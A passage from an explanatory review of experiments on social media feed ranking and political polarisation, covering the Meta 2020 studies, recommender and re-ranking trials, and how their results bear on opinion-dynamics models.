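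A second dispute concerns Meta's role. Nyhan and colleagues state that the lead academics took no money from the company, controlled the analysis and the text, and registered their plans before the data were available. Meta could not block publication. But Tech Policy Press's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that the company was closely involved in shaping the questions and methods. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a published exchange between critics and two of the project's academics, argues that outsiders cannot replicate findings that depend on a platform's own classifiers. It also objects that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

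In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney, the academic Marian-Andrei Rizoiu raises a different objection to the misinformation experiment. Meta counted a source as untrustworthy only after its fact-checkers had caught it twice, so undetected misinformation stayed in both groups' feeds. The intervention removed about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Rizoiu considers the study good science but warns against using it to argue that moderation makes no difference.

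Another paper from the project, by González-Bailón and colleagues, concluded that Facebook's ranking increased ideological segregation, the extent to which liberals and conservatives see different news. Solomon Messing, a co-author of the 2015 Facebook study, argues in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that this analysis greatly overstates ranking's effect because it classifies news by website. The same site can publish some articles that mostly liberals share and others that mostly conservatives share.

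New experiments are unlikely to settle these arguments. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Meta no longer has the same incentives to cooperate and that the platforms have changed. Instagram, for example, moved to a heavily algorithmic feed after the experiment with chronological feeds.

### Slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site

In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) avoided both problems by building their own platform. It looked like YouTube and used videos and recommendations collected from it. Participants first answered a survey. A week later they saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, which they could watch or skip. They then chose their next video from four recommendations, and could watch up to five videos before answering a second survey.

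A balanced recommender offered equal numbers of videos from each side. A slanted one mostly offered videos from the same side as the last video the participant had watched. It was designed to create a filter bubble, and its slant was stronger than that of YouTube's own recommendations. Participants could choose, skip, like and dislike videos, unlike the passive users in many models.

The slanted recommender changed what people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but had little effect on their policy views. The 2023 version of the study covered three experiments with 7,851 people, and the version published in 2025 covered four with nearly 9,000 people, with the same conclusion.

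These experiments measured people's positions on one issue, which is close to an opinion in the models. The results therefore count against the idea that a few slanted recommendations quickly shift those positions. However, a single session of five videos cannot show what years of viewing would do. Liu and colleagues also stress that they did not test people who may be particularly easy to influence, and that academic experiments cannot reliably detect very small effects.

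### Ranking posts by their hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues targeted hostile content, whereas the experiments described so far changed the order of posts, the side they came from or their source. They built a browser extension that re-ranked participants' For You feeds on X as they scrolled. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated a post as polarising if it had at least four.

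The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three days were a baseline. It had 1,256 participants in two parallel trials, each with its own control group. The researchers asked people to rate how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100.

| Trial | Participants | Change in exposure to polarising posts | Change in warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
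| Fewer polarising posts | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees |
| More polarising posts | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees |

Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term rise in affective polarisation in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, with a range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first trial. Participants who saw fewer polarising posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted.

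Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) later ran a larger and longer trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, which changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The 9,386 participants received either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives.

| Alternative ranking | Users | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Move constructive posts up | 1,312 | Lower, not significant |
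| Move constructive posts up and toxic ones down | 1,400 | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Add posts that challenge political stereotypes | 1,391 | Lower, not significant |
| Replace political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | 1,433 | Lower, not significant |
| Add news from credible, politically varied sources | 1,444 | −0.044 standard deviations |

Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, narrowing the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. They spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms. Empathy for the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly.

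These results may differ only slightly from those of the Meta experiments, which they appear to contradict. Guess and colleagues designed their study to detect effects of 0.032 standard deviations or more, so they could have missed one of 0.027. The like-minded experiment could detect effects as small as 0.019, so its null result is harder to explain by sample size alone. It may have found no effect because it changed which side posts came from but barely changed their tone, with uncivil posts falling only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. The platform may also matter, since about a third of the posts that Piccardi's participants saw on X were political, compared with 7 per cent for the median Facebook user. The two re-ranking trials agree on the direction of the effect, which matters because Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes and found a significant effect on only three.

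### A shift of the average, not separate clusters

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed moved political views in one direction. In a model where the feed shows people more of their own side, liberals should become more liberal and conservatives more conservative. X's feed more closely resembled models in which a platform sends everyone the same message. The exception was activists' posts, which the feed did match to the user's own side, but people who switched the ranked feed on did not become more likely to follow liberal activists.

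The effect also seems to have differed by party. Republicans and independents accounted for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, but bounded-confidence models would predict this pattern for a conservative message that lies beyond most Democrats' threshold.

If the pattern is real, the feed could increase opinion polarisation without creating two clusters. Suppose half the population is at 0.3 and half at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most conservative. If only the second group moves, to 0.72, the average opinion rises from 0.50 to 0.51 and the variance rises by about 10 per cent.

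Measures of affective polarisation would not reveal this, because they concern feelings and not positions. Gauthier and colleagues found a change in positions but not in feelings, while the re-ranking trials changed feelings and did not aim to change positions. The experiments most relevant to the models are therefore those that measured issue positions: the X experiment, the chronological and like-minded experiments on Facebook, and the YouTube-like experiments.

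### How much influence a post can have

The like-minded experiment allows a rough test of the assumption by Rossi and colleagues that every item shown shifts the user's opinion, though the calculation below is not from either paper. If a post from a like-minded source counts as +1, one from the other side as −1 and any other as 0, the average score per post falls from 0.33 in the unchanged feed to 0.08 in the changed one.

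In Rossi's example, posts and the user's innate opinion have equal weight, so the settled opinion should move by half of that difference, or about 0.12 on a scale from −1 to +1. If opinions were spread evenly over the scale, this would be about 0.21 standard deviations. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. To reduce the predicted effect to 0.03 standard deviations, a post would need only about one-thirteenth of the weight of the innate opinion. The experiment therefore counts against models in which users quickly adopt the opinions in the posts they see.

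The experiment's result does not count against slow influence. If each political post closed only 0.01 per cent of the distance between a user's current opinion and the one they would eventually reach, someone who saw 18 political posts a day would take about a year to move halfway. In the surveys after the election, 6 to 13 weeks into the experiment, an eventual effect of 0.21 would have appeared as only 0.02 to 0.03, close to the limit of what the study could detect. Many simulations run for thousands of rounds before opinions settle, and an experiment of a few weeks may cover only the beginning of such a process.

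Passive influence is only one possible reason for small effects. The active users in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model would hold on to their innate opinions, and Friedkin and Johnsen's stubborn users would move only slightly. Facebook users reacted more to the like-minded posts that remained, which suggests that people choose what to engage with, but these experiments cannot separate stubbornness from selective attention.

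### Effects that spread from person to person

Each trial changed the feeds of scattered individuals while their friends kept the old ones, which matters a great deal in the network models. In the earlier example based on Chitra and Musco's theorem, each person has 90 ties to allies and ten to opponents, and removing nine of the ten opposing ties for everyone moves opinions from ±0.05 to ±0.33.

If the recommender does this to just one person, then by the same formula that person moves only from 0.048 to 0.057, because their 90 allies still hear from the other side and pass on its moderating influence. Changing everyone's feed has about 30 times the effect that an experiment on one person would measure, so a null result in such an experiment is weak evidence against the model's main prediction.

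Cunningham (2023), in a blog post on the Meta experiments, reached a similar conclusion without an opinion model. The experiments ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. But they changed each user's feed without changing those of friends and family, lasted only a short time, and took place after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than such experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, or about 27% to 55% of the 40-year rise.

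A large effect is possible but not established, and Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the increase in affective polarisation in the United States, which had been growing for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, it grew most in the groups least likely to use the internet. Other countries show no consistent rise, and Americans also get much of their partisan news from cable television and talk radio.

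Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have a stronger effect if a platform applied them to everyone. Less polarised users tend to like and share posts that are less polarising, which would improve their friends' feeds, and politicians and journalists might change what they post to suit the new ranking. The trial could not measure either effect, and it could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

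For the same reason, changing separate users' feeds for a few weeks also cannot show whether a population would split into clusters that no longer influence each other, whether a network would divide before opinions do, or how long a biased feed would delay agreement. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' live rankings, participants' reactions changed what later participants saw, but the study measured clicks, not opinions. The X experiment came closest to the network models by showing that a ranked feed can change whom people follow, though only over seven weeks.

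To test these predictions, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole groups of connected people and track them for much longer. Browser extensions work only for people who agree to install them, so such a trial would probably need a platform's help. Tucker and Allen, in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, note that platforms rarely cooperate, and that even when they do, later changes to a platform may invalidate the findings.
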